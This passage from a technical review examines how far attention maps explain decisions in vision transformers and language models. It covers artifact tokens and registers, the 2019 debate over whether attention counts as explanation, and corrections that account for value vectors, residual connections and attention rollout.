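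The attention maps looked much cleaner, but their overlap with outlined objects improved unevenly. Mean intersection over union rose from 34.7 to 40.0 per cent for OpenCLIP and from 38.3 to 38.9 for DINOv2. The DINOv2 model trained with registers scored 33.9, lower than the version with artifacts. Removing the bright spots therefore doesn't guarantee that the remaining attention matches the object.

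Jiang and colleagues removed the artifacts from OpenCLIP by setting the register neurons to zero, without giving the model a replacement. Its accuracy fell from 71.3 to 55.6 per cent. Accuracy returned to 71.3 per cent when they gave each attention head one additional key and value, computed by averaging over 1,000 images.

The storage account doesn't easily explain this result, because the added key and value were the same for every image and so couldn't contain information about any particular one. On this task, OpenCLIP seems to have needed something to attend to, whether or not it held a summary of the image. Jiang and colleagues therefore think registers work mainly as attention biases, which are fixed adjustments to the attention step. But they ran this test on only one model and one task, so other models may still use the stored information.

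Both results could be true. Layer normalisation rescales every token before the attention step, so a token doesn't attract attention merely because its norm is large. But the register neurons write mostly to the same few components of the vector. After rescaling, these components would still dominate, giving artifact tokens from different images similar keys and values. A probe could still identify the aircraft from the smaller components, even if they had little effect on attention.

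### Which findings held up in 2026

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, March 2026) repeated the original experiments and extended them to more models, including Swin and PVT. These two hierarchical designs process images at several resolutions and have no [CLS] token.

| Original finding | Result of the reassessment |
|---|---|
| Attention artifacts are tokens with a large norm | Held for DINOv2-g but not for DINOv2-L |
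| Large models develop large-norm tokens | Held, but several small models have them too |
| These tokens appear on patches that resemble their neighbours | Held for DINOv2-g, DeiT-III and OpenCLIP; weak in Swin and absent in PVT |
| They contain little local information | Clear for DINOv2-g; mixed elsewhere |
| They contain global information | Held for DINOv2-g, DeiT-III and OpenCLIP; slight in Swin and reversed in PVT |
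| Registers remove artifacts without reducing accuracy | Held for DINOv2, the only family with ready-made versions to compare |

The result in the first row affects how researchers should look for artifacts. In DINOv2-L, Baxevanakis and colleagues found patches that drew very high attention but didn't have a large norm. Part of the mismatch may come from measuring the norms at the end of the last layer, whereas the last attention map depends on the tokens as they enter that layer. Jiang and colleagues had looked for outliers one layer earlier because they noticed that the largest norms in DINOv2-L drop in the last layer. Some of the high-attention tokens may therefore have had large norms when the model computed the attention weights.

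Darcet and colleagues had already seen outliers in the "Base" sizes of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, and they based their size threshold on DINOv2 alone, so the later finding about model size contradicts their work less than it may seem to. The reassessment adds that OpenCLIP-B has at least as many large-norm tokens as the much bigger OpenCLIP-H, so size can't be the only cause.

Baxevanakis and colleagues' summary supports the original claim, that outliers hold less local information, more strongly than their results do. In DINOv2-g, a probe correctly located 45.5 per cent of normal tokens but only 7.6 per cent of outliers. In OpenCLIP-B, it located slightly more of the outliers (8.2 against 6.8 per cent), although its average distance error was larger for them. In PVT, it located every outlier correctly. The pixel reconstruction results fit the claim better, since reconstruction was worse from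 outliers in every model except Swin.

The evidence for global information was more consistent among the standard vision transformers. Classifying an image from an outlier instead of a normal token raised ImageNet accuracy from 50.0 to 68.3 per cent in DINOv2-g, from 59.2 to 69.5 in OpenCLIP-B, and from 69.2 to 79.0 in DeiT-III-M. The advantage was only 1.4 points in DINOv2-S, which has no distinct artifacts. Baxevanakis and colleagues counted the 2 per cent of tokens with the largest norms as outliers in every model, so the outliers in DINOv2-S are just the upper end of an ordinary range of norms.

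They didn't find the cause. The register neurons explain how a trained model produces artifacts, but not why training creates those neurons.

### Other explanations of the cause

Darcet and colleagues found no artifacts in a masked autoencoder, a model that learns by reconstructing hidden patches. Its training doesn't require a summary of the whole image. Perhaps artifacts develop when training rewards such a summary and does little to keep each patch's information in place.

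Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, develop a similar idea called lazy aggregation. The label applies to the whole image, background patches are plentiful, and attention lets any patch pass information to any other. The model can therefore spread information about the object into the background and still get the label right. To test this, they found the patch whose final vector was most similar to the [CLS] vector and checked whether it lay inside a box around the object. It did in 42.7 per cent of images with a standard vision transformer, compared with 68.4 per cent with ResNet, an older type of network without attention. Adding registers removed the large norms, but the transformer's figure barely changed, at 41.5 per cent.

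Restricting attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller model raised its figure from 50.1 to 59.8 per cent, as the theory predicts, but lowered its classification accuracy from 72.3 to 63.9 per cent. Shi and colleagues conclude that large norms are a late symptom of lazy aggregation.

But similarity to the [CLS] token differs from attention. DINO, which is known for its clean attention maps, scored only 45.3 per cent on the same test. Lazy aggregation may well be real and still not explain the bright spots, because DINO seems to have lazy aggregation without them.

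A second explanation is that tokens compete with one another. In *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) found that two or three patch tokens per image typically become "massive" and draw attention from all the others. When they masked the most prominent one in CLIP ViT-L/14, another token grew large and took its place. Masking that one brought out a third, and the order was roughly fixed. They propose that the candidates suppress one another through attention, which keeps most of them dormant. They use "artifact token" only for these dormant substitutes. Whatever the mechanism, tokens at several places in the image can evidently play the same role.

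A third explanation connects artifacts to attention sinks, the tokens in language models that receive a lot of attention almost regardless of their content. A head's attention weights must sum to one even when no token has useful information for it, and placing the weight on a token with a value close to zero barely changes the head's output. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes artifacts in vision transformers as biases of this kind, which keep attention stable.

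*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes such "no-op" sinks, which let a head do almost nothing, from "broadcast" sinks, which distribute shared information to other tokens. This distinction could explain why researchers keep finding evidence both for storage and for a mere bias. In the vision transformers it examined, some heads used sinks on nearly 80 per cent of images, while neighbouring heads never did. Both this paper and the survey conclude that registers move the sinks elsewhere but do not eliminate them.

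Two other proposals have weaker support. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, suggest that outliers hold texture and background structure. They split the tokens' activations into simpler features and found that removing the most active outlier features reduced the similarity of the model's representations by only 0.31 per cent, against 48.17 per cent for register features. However, they studied layer 8 of DINOv2-small, and neither Darcet and colleagues nor Baxevanakis and colleagues found distinct outliers in models of that size. Their outliers may therefore have been ordinary background tokens, which would be expected to contain texture.

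Position embeddings are another possible cause, according to *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (Mamtani, 2025), which summarises earlier work on cleaning up vision transformer features. The paper also describes similar artifacts in Vision Mamba, a network without self-attention. If those artifacts have the same origin, the softmax can't be the only cause.

### What a bright background patch means

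Suppose that in one attention head, the [CLS] token gives a weight of 0.3 to a patch of sky. It then receives 0.3 times the sky token's value. A heat map shows the 0.3 at the patch's position in the photograph, but this indicates that the model is using information about the sky only if the value still contains that information.

An artifact token's value vector probably doesn't describe the patch at that token's position. The vector may be close to zero, so the head gathers almost nothing from it. It may be nearly the same for every image and act as a fixed bias, or it may summarize the whole image. The heat map looks the same in all three cases. The attention weight correctly shows which token the model draws on, but the token's position doesn't show what information the model gets from it.

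Jiang and colleagues found direct evidence that an artifact displaces the content of its patch. They showed CLIP photographs of objects with the wrong name written on them, and it chose the written name 50.5 per cent of the time. Moving the artifacts onto the text reduced this to 7.5 per cent, about the same as covering the text with a plain colour (7.6 per cent). The text patches now had the large norms that attract attention, but the text had almost no effect on the answer.

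This makes artifacts hard to tell apart from real shortcuts. A classifier that recognises boats by the water and one that stores an artifact in a water patch can both produce a bright patch there. Moving the artifact into an extra token would help distinguish the two cases. If the bright patch disappears and the prediction stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on the water at that spot.

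A deletion test can also mislead here by making the computation in a high-attention patch look unimportant. Painting over a patch of sky may barely change the prediction, because the model hardly needed those pixels and another patch can take over the artifact's role. But the model does need the computation itself. Switching off the register neurons lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by almost 16 points.

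*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that answer questions about images. When the researchers removed a sink among the image tokens in models with full attention, its weight went to a sink among the text tokens instead of to the relevant object. The answers stayed nearly the same even though the attention map changed.

Registers make attention maps less misleading, but the usual heat map leaves out the registers' own weights because they have no place on the patch grid. If the registers received 0.6 of the [CLS] token's attention, the map would show only the remaining 0.4, and min-max rescaling would stretch those weights to the full brightness range. The viewer would see a clean outline of the boat and no sign that most of the attention had gone to the registers. Printing the registers' share beside the map would fix this.

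Artifacts are therefore noise to someone who wants to know which parts of the image mattered, but they are not random. They form on predictable kinds of patch, a few identifiable neurons control them, and in OpenCLIP removing them without a replacement damages the model. The speckle that the softmax produces from small differences between irrelevant patches is closer to random noise, and the model may lose nothing without it. A statistical filter that only checks whether a weight is larger than chance would produce could keep an artifact, because the artifact's high weight is not due to chance.

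## What did the dispute over attention as explanation show?

Before artifact tokens became a known problem in vision transformers, language researchers had already argued over whether attention weights explain a model's decisions at all. The argument began in 2019 with *Attention is not Explanation* and a reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*. Neither side claimed that a heat map gives the one true reason for a prediction, and much of their disagreement was about which experiments could show that it doesn't.

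Most of the experiments used recurrent networks with a single attention layer. An encoder, typically a BiLSTM (a recurrent network that processes the text forwards and backwards), turns each word into a vector that also reflects the surrounding words. The attention layer computes a weighted average of these vectors, and a classifier takes the average as input. Each text has only one set of weights, so there is no need to choose a layer or average over heads.

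### Do the weights agree with other measures of importance?

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should change the prediction. They tested both ideas on ten datasets, including film reviews, news articles, hospital records and questions about short texts.

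For the first test, they used the same two kinds of measure as Meister and colleagues: gradients, computed with the attention weights held fixed, and leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when a word is removed. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.37 means the rankings agree on about 68 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

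| Dataset | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, no mixing of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

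Where the table gives a range, the two values are for the two classes. Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed much better with each other than with attention, by more than 0.2 on average.

The last column is for a simpler encoder that processes each word separately. Some of the high agreement between its two rankings is expected because, when the attention weights are fixed and words don't mix, a word's gradient is its attention weight multiplied by a factor that depends on the word itself. The column is more useful as a control. In a BiLSTM, a word also affects the vectors of other words, and Jain and Wallace suspected that this was why agreement fell.

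### Different weights, same prediction

For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors and shuffled the attention weights among them 100 times per text. The median change in the output was often tiny, even when one word had originally held a large share of the weight. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between the weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that don't overlap. On many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to that maximum.

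In one negative film review, the original heat map highlighted the word "waste", and the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. The search found weights that highlighted "was" instead but gave the same probability. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction, so a heat map of either is misleading. However, changing the weights did change the prediction for hospital records that the model classified as showing diabetes, probably because a few words were nearly decisive.

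Some algebra shows why the search usually succeeds. Let $s_t$ be the score that the classifier would give to the vector of word $t$ alone. Since the classifier is linear up to its final squashing function, the score for the whole text is

$$z = \sum_t \alpha_t s_t$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight of word $t$. Any weights with the same weighted average give the same prediction. An IMDB review has 179 words on average, which leaves 178 weights free to vary and only one number to preserve. And if the BiLSTM has spread "this is a bad review" across all the vectors, the scores $s_t$ are all similar and even random weights will do. The attention layer may be working exactly as designed in that case, but "waste" still isn't the reason for the prediction.

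### Erasing what the model attends to

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that attention weights identify the most important vectors entering the attention layer, whatever words those vectors came from. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the classifier again. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible classes.

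Removing the item with the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random item. But the difference was often close to zero, even when the two items' weights differed by 0.4. For the recurrent models that attended to whole sentences, in 84 to 90 per cent of texts neither removal changed the predicted class.

The same algebra helps here. Removing item $t$ and rescaling the other weights changes the score by

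$$\frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\,(z - s_t)$$

so the effect depends on the weight and on how far the item's own score is from the average. Suppose a review has three sentences with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and scores of 2, 2 and −4. The total is 1.4. Removing the second sentence lowers it by 0.26, while removing the third raises it by 0.6, although the third has only a third of the second's weight. If all three sentences scored 2, removing any of them would change nothing. Serrano and Smith offer a similar explanation: a text often makes its topic clear in several places, so the model can do without any one of them.

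They also removed items one at a time until the predicted class changed. Removing items in order of attention usually took fewer removals than a random order, but often more than ordering them by the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. Many predictions changed only after they had removed most of the items.

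This comparison favours gradients somewhat. A gradient has a sign, so it can rank the items that support the predicted class first, which attention weights can't do because they have no sign. In the example, the third sentence counts against the prediction, and removing it makes the prediction harder to overturn. Attention could therefore do worse even if it measured the size of every item's influence perfectly. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that a looser definition of importance would count influence towards any class. However, someone who presents a heat map as the reason a model chose "boat" makes the stricter claim, and the result does count against that claim.

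Attention did much better in models without an encoder, where ranking by attention weight worked about as well as ranking by gradient, or better. This result and Jain and Wallace's results for separately processed words support what is probably the most useful finding of the early papers, that attention weights are a better guide to which words matter when each vector contains information about only one word.

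### Why changing the weights may prove little

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the alternative weights. A model learns the parameters that produce its attention weights together with all its other parameters. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and searched for new weights separately for each text. They did not show that a trained model could produce such weights across a whole dataset.

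This is a strong objection to the search, which had so much freedom that it was almost bound to succeed. It is a weaker objection to the shuffling, which tests whether the existing model's output depends on where the weights fall. That is a reasonable question, and for someone explaining a model already in use, it seems more relevant than whether a retrained model could make the same predictions with other weights.

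The other objection is that an explanation need not be unique. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe attention as "an explanation; not the explanation". If a photograph shows both a hull and a sail, and either would be enough for the model to recognise a boat, a map of the hull isn't wrong just because a map of the sail would also have been right. This defence works when both maps show something that could support the prediction, but it doesn't help much with the word "was", which doesn't indicate whether a film is good. The vector at that position may be informative, but the heat map shows the reader only the word.

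### Four tests of whether attention matters

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, using BiLSTMs on six of Jain and Wallace's datasets. The first test fixed all the attention weights at the same value and retrained the model. If it did as well, learned attention was unnecessary and there was little point in interpreting it. The F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News, so they dropped both datasets from the later tests. Jain and Wallace had found some of their lowest correlations on 20 Newsgroups, so part of their most striking evidence comes from a task that barely benefits from learned attention.

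They then trained eight models from different random starting points and compared their attention weights. The weights stayed fairly similar on short film-review sentences from the SST dataset. On hospital records of patients without diabetes, they varied so much that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights seemed less remarkable. But if models that differ only in their starting point highlight different words in the same record, an attention map is a poor guide to what matters in the record, though it may still be faithful to its model.

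The third test gave a BiLSTM's attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. It compared the results with those from equal weights, weights the simpler model learned itself, and weights from the adversarial models in the fourth test.

| Model and weights (F1 score) | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
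| BiLSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Isolated words, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Isolated words, own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Isolated words, BiLSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Isolated words, adversarial weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better on all four datasets with the BiLSTM's weights than with its own, so those weights can't be arbitrary. They contain information about which words are useful for the task, but this doesn't quite show that they are faithful, meaning that they reflect what this particular BiLSTM relied on.

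For the fourth test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a new BiLSTM to match the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. For each text, the training minimised

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the new model and $b$ the original. TVD measures how far the predictions differ, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) how far the weights differ, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second counts. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this produces one model that has to work on every text.

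Adversarial training often produced models that performed about as well as the originals with very different attention weights. One adversarial model for IMDB had an F1 score of 0.905, about the same as the original, although the divergence between their weights averaged 0.615 out of a possible 0.69. On the diabetes records, the F1 score fell to 0.690 at a similar divergence. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can be manipulated, but much less easily than the search on individual texts had suggested.

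They also note that the adversarial weights did badly in the model that processes each word in isolation, except on the anaemia records, and take this as a sign that the original weights captured something meaningful. But this result also supports Jain and Wallace. An adversarial BiLSTM can carry information from "waste" to the vector at "was" and attend to that vector. The isolated-word model receives only "was" at that position, so the weights are useless to it. The adversarial BiLSTM is then a properly trained model that predicts well but has a misleading heat map, as Jain and Wallace had warned.

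### Where the argument went next

In *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) surveyed the papers that followed. They quote Wiegreffe and Pinter's distinction between "an explanation" and "the explanation", and report that whether attention counts as explanation depends on the task, the type of model and whether an explanation has to be faithful or plausible. For example, Vashishth and colleagues found that altering the weights has little effect when a recurrent network classifies a single text, but seriously harms performance in translation, in tasks that compare two texts, and in networks built on self-attention, such as transformers.

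The survey also casts doubt on the one test that both sides had accepted in 2019. Neely and colleagues compared attention with five other explanation methods and found only slight agreement among any of them. They concluded that disagreement with another method shouldn't count against an explanation. In recent image experiments, too, how well attention does depends a good deal on what it is compared with. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) found that Grad-CAM, a method based on gradients, did no better than random on a small vision transformer, while attention rollout did much better. In *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026), however, rollout came last of four methods in a test that removed patches in order of importance.

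In a more worrying experiment, also described by Bibal and colleagues, Pruthi and colleagues trained models, including the transformer BERT, on gender-biased data and penalised attention to words such as "he" and "she". The models kept using these words, but the words disappeared from the attention maps, and people who saw the maps wrongly believed that the models were unbiased. The models' own attention layers produced the attention weights, without a separate search for each text, so the main objection to Jain and Wallace's alternative weights doesn't apply.

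The survey also reports a philosophical objection from Grimsley and colleagues, who say that attention weights can't provide a causal explanation because nobody can change them while keeping the rest of the model the same. This seems too strong for the last layer, where an experimenter can replace the weights without changing anything before them and measure the effect. The objection is more serious for earlier layers, where changing the weights would also alter all the later attention weights.

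More recent papers have not settled the matter. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) says that attention maps can suggest hypotheses, but that testing those hypotheses requires changing the heads and observing the result. The review *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) still describes the difference between attention as a mechanism and attention as an explanation as an active research question. Ayyar and colleagues, who work on images, cite both *Attention is not Explanation* and the survey, and try to improve attention maps by filtering them.

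### A model simple enough to solve

In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) chose a model small enough that they could derive formulas for its explanations and compare them directly. The model has one attention layer with several heads and uses the output at a [CLS] token to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It is closer to a vision transformer than a BiLSTM is, but it has no residual connections or MLP blocks.

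With a single head, the output $f$ is again a weighted average of word scores, $\sum_t \alpha_t s_t$. Each score $s_t$ comes from multiplying the word's value vector by the classifier's weights. For this case, their formula for the gradient with respect to the vector $e_t$ of word $t$ becomes

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t\left[W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{s_t - f}{\sqrt{d}}\,W_k^\top q\right]$$

where $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce values and keys, $W_\ell$ is the classifier, $q$ is the [CLS] query and $d$ is its length. The first term in the brackets describes how changing the word changes the content it passes on, and is the same for every word. The second describes how the change affects the attention that the word receives. The attention weight multiplies both, which explains why gradients and attention are often correlated in simple models. But the gradient also depends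 on the classifier, which the attention weight ignores.

They also analysed LIME, a method that removes random sets of words, records the outputs and fits a linear model to them. A word's coefficient in the linear model is its importance. For a long text in which every word is different, and again with one head, the coefficient is approximately

$$\beta_t \approx \frac{3}{2}\left(\alpha_t s_t - \alpha_{h,t}\, s_{h,t}\right)$$

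where $h$ marks the values for a text made up entirely of the placeholder that LIME substitutes for removed words. If a word has an attention weight of 0.4 and a score of zero, it contributes nothing to the output, and the first term vanishes. If its score is negative, it counts against a positive rating. An attention map would show the word as equally bright in both cases.

Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME provide more useful insights than attention weights. Their formulas prove that the methods measure different things. The conclusion about usefulness is a judgement, though a reasonable one if the goal is to explain the output.

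They also tried a model with six layers and six heads. On one negative review, the correlation between LIME's coefficients and the first layer's average attention was −0.42, but it was 0.67 when they ignored the coefficients' signs. Attention seems to have roughly tracked the size of each word's influence but not its direction, although a single review is very little evidence.

### Which objections apply to a vision transformer?

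The recurrent networks were in one respect the best case for attention as an explanation, because everything the classifier received had passed through a single set of attention weights. In ViT-Base, the residual connection adds the last layer's attention output to a [CLS] vector that already holds information gathered in 11 earlier layers. If that vector already identifies the boat, shuffling the last layer's weights might not change the prediction, and the usual heat map would show only a small, late addition. The patch tokens have also exchanged information in those layers, as words do in a BiLSTM. Residual connections help preserve each patch's own content, so the mixing isn't necessarily worse than in a BiLSTM, but Jain and Wallace's warning about mixed vectors still applies.

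The argument from alternative weights also applies to vision transformers, though in a weaker form. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that a binary classifier leaves the weights unusually free because it has only one output to preserve. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 outputs, but each head in ViT-Base produces only 64 numbers from 197 weights that must sum to 1. The weights can therefore vary in at least 132 independent ways without changing those numbers, so every image has other attention maps that would give exactly the same scores for all 1,000 classes. This doesn't show how different those maps could look, since no weight can be negative, or whether a trained model would produce them.

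Measuring how different two maps look is also harder for images. If all the attention moves from one patch of the hull to the next, the Jensen–Shannon divergence reaches its maximum, but a viewer would still conclude that the model attended to the hull. An alternative map is a problem only if it suggests a different reason for the prediction, such as the water. A large divergence was better evidence with the words "waste" and "was", because neighbouring words rarely mean the same thing.

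Overlapping content also weakens tests that remove one item at a time. Removing a single patch of the hull leaves many others, so that patch's leave-one-out score may be close to zero even if the model relies heavily on the hull. An experimenter would have to remove groups of patches to test for that reliance.

Kendall's τ has a related problem, because it counts every pair of patches equally. Suppose only 10 of the 196 patches matter, and attention and the gradient both rank these 10 highest and in the same order. If the two rankings order the other 186 patches at random, τ will be only about 0.10, even though they agree perfectly on the patches that matter. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that irrelevant words might lower their correlations, but argued that the same noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which stayed high. This only partly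 answers the objection, because gradients and leave-one-out scores both come from the model's output and could agree even about tiny effects. For images, it would be better to compare only the highest-ranked patches.

Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed while computing gradients, and their models had only one attention layer. Repeating the gradient test on ViT-Base would also require choosing whether to fix only the last layer's weights or all 144 attention matrices, and the two choices could give different rankings.

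Dosovitskiy and colleagues' version without a [CLS] token took a plain average of the patch tokens and did about as well, which makes it roughly equivalent to the test with equal weights. By Wiegreffe and Pinter's standard, this suggests that the learned [CLS] weights are not necessary for the task. The patches still exchanged information through learned attention, however, so the result is not evidence against attention in general. Vashishth and colleagues' finding shows that self-attention networks need their learned attention weights, but not that one row of one layer explains a decision.

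The test with isolated words is unlikely to work for images. The word "waste" suggests a bad review even out of context, but a white patch of 16 by 16 pixels could belong to a boat, a fridge or a cloud. If a model that saw each patch separately performed poorly using a vision transformer's attention weights, we would learn little about the weights.

Lopardo and colleagues' exact formulas don't carry over to a model with 12 layers, residual connections and MLP blocks, but their point about signs does, and it matters more with 1,000 classes than with two. A raw attention map doesn't depend on the class being explained, however many layers or heads the model has. The same map would have to show why the model chose "boat", why it gave "submarine" the second-highest score and why it rejected "fridge".

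Jiang and colleagues came close to the experiment that both sides of the original dispute wanted when they moved OpenCLIP's artifacts into an extra token. The heat maps changed but the accuracy didn't, and the model still computed its own attention weights rather than having arbitrary ones imposed on it. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that every prediction stayed the same, but it suggests that, at least for artifacts, a vision transformer can have a noticeably different heat map and still make much the same decisions.

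## What does an attention weight leave out of the decision?

An attention weight leaves out the value vector it multiplies. In each head, the [CLS] token receives every patch token's value vector multiplied by that patch's weight, so a patch with a large weight can still change the decision very little if its value vector is small. A raw attention map also leaves out the residual connections, the MLP blocks, the mixing of information between patches in earlier layers, and the class being explained. Researchers have tried to correct for all of these omissions, but their corrections also rest on assumptions.

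### The value vector

Suppose that a head in the last layer gives a weight of 0.7 to a patch of sky and 0.3 to a patch of the hull. Leave out the MLP block and layer normalisation for now, so that the score for "boat" is the dot product of the [CLS] vector with the classifier's weights for that class. Those weights define a direction, and only the part of a value vector that lies along it affects the score. If that component is 0.1 for the sky and 2 for the hull, the patches contribute

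$$0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.07 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$$

The hull accounts for about 90 per cent of what the head adds to the score, although the sky is more than twice as bright on the attention map.

A component can also be negative. If the sky's component were −1, it would contribute −0.7 and the head as a whole would lower the boat score by 0.1, but the attention map would look the same.

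Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured part of this gap in BERT-base, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, like ViT-Base. They wrote the output of a head for token $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the value vector of token $j$ after the output matrix. They then replaced the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ with the length of the whole term, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$.

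Across 992 Wikipedia passages, the length of $f(x)$ typically varied by about 22 per cent either side of its average. For ordinary words, length and attention weight were practically unrelated (a rank correlation of −0.06), so the correction is usually modest. The big exception was [SEP], a marker that separates passages and often receives a very large weight. Its correlation was −0.69, meaning that the more attention it received, the shorter its vector tended to be, and little information passed. Artifact tokens in OpenCLIP look similar, with outliers in the keys but not in the values.

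However, a value vector's length doesn't show whether the vector raises, lowers or has no effect on a class score. A long value vector at right angles to the "boat" direction adds nothing to the boat score, and two equally long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. The norm-based analysis therefore gives a better estimate of how much a token passes on, but doesn't measure how that affects a class score.

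### The residual connection and the MLP

The attention step adds to a vector that the token already has. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, calculated how much of each token's new vector came from other tokens. Their mixing ratio is

$$r = \frac{\lVert \text{from other tokens} \rVert}{\lVert \text{from other tokens} \rVert + \lVert \text{from the token itself} \rVert}$$

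where the token's own part includes both its attention to itself and the residual connection. The answer depended heavily on what they included.

| Included in the calculation | BERT-base (%) | RoBERTa-base (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Weights and value vectors | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Weights, with the residual connection assumed to count equally | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Weights, value vectors and the measured residual connection | 22.3 | 19.6 |
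| The same, with layer normalisation | 18.8 | 16.2 |

Judging by the attention weights alone, nearly all of a token's output comes from other tokens, but that share drops to less than a fifth when the whole attention block is included. *GlobEnc* (2022), a later method for language models, also interprets these low ratios as a sign that the model preserves its tokens more than it mixes them.

I would expect the numbers to differ in a vision transformer.

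The last row of the table doesn't carry over to ViT-Base, because BERT normalises after adding the residual connection and ViT-Base normalises before the attention step. In BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues found relatively strong mixing into [MASK] tokens, which stand in for hidden words and have no content of their own. A vision transformer's [CLS] token also starts without any image content, so its mixing ratio could be well above a fifth.

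The MLP block, which Kobayashi and colleagues left out, causes a different difficulty because its output isn't a sum of separate contributions. For example, a simplified neuron might output the amount by which its input exceeds 1, and 0 otherwise. If the hull and sail patches each add 0.6 to the input, the output is 0.2. With only one of them, it is 0. Nothing in the computation determines how to divide the 0.2 between the two patches, so an explanation method needs an added rule for doing so.

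*Token Transformation Matters* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) proposes TokenTM, a method for vision transformers that adjusts attention weights for how each layer changes the token vectors. It treats the MLP block as an attention step in which every token attends only to itself. TokenTM multiplies each weight by the ratio of the token vector's length after the transformation to its length before, and by a factor that grows with the similarity between the old and new directions. A background patch with a high weight then counts for less if the layer shrinks its vector.

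TokenTM's direction factor assumes that a token matters more if its vector changes direction less, which is questionable. If a layer turned a vague "white shape" vector towards the "boat" direction, the factor would fall just as the token became useful. TokenTM also uses gradients of the class probability, which may partly compensate.

### What a late patch token stands for

By the last layer of ViT-Base, the token at the hull's position has gathered information from the rest of the image 11 times, but the heat map still shows that token's attention weight at the hull's position. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* that arranging tokens back into a grid is a visualisation step and doesn't imply that the model represents space that way internally.

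Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, saw the effect in a six-layer language model that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They compared the [CLS] token's attention with leave-one-out scores, which they computed by blanking out each word in turn. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, 0.10 in the second, slightly negative in the next two and 0.29 in the last.

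Their remedy, attention rollout, traces the weights back to the input. It averages each layer's attention matrix over the heads, mixes the result equally with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(12)}\hat{A}^{(11)}\cdots\hat{A}^{(1)}$$

The [CLS] row of $R$ is used as the map. Each entry is a sum over all routes from an input patch to the final [CLS] token, where each route contributes the product of the weights along it.

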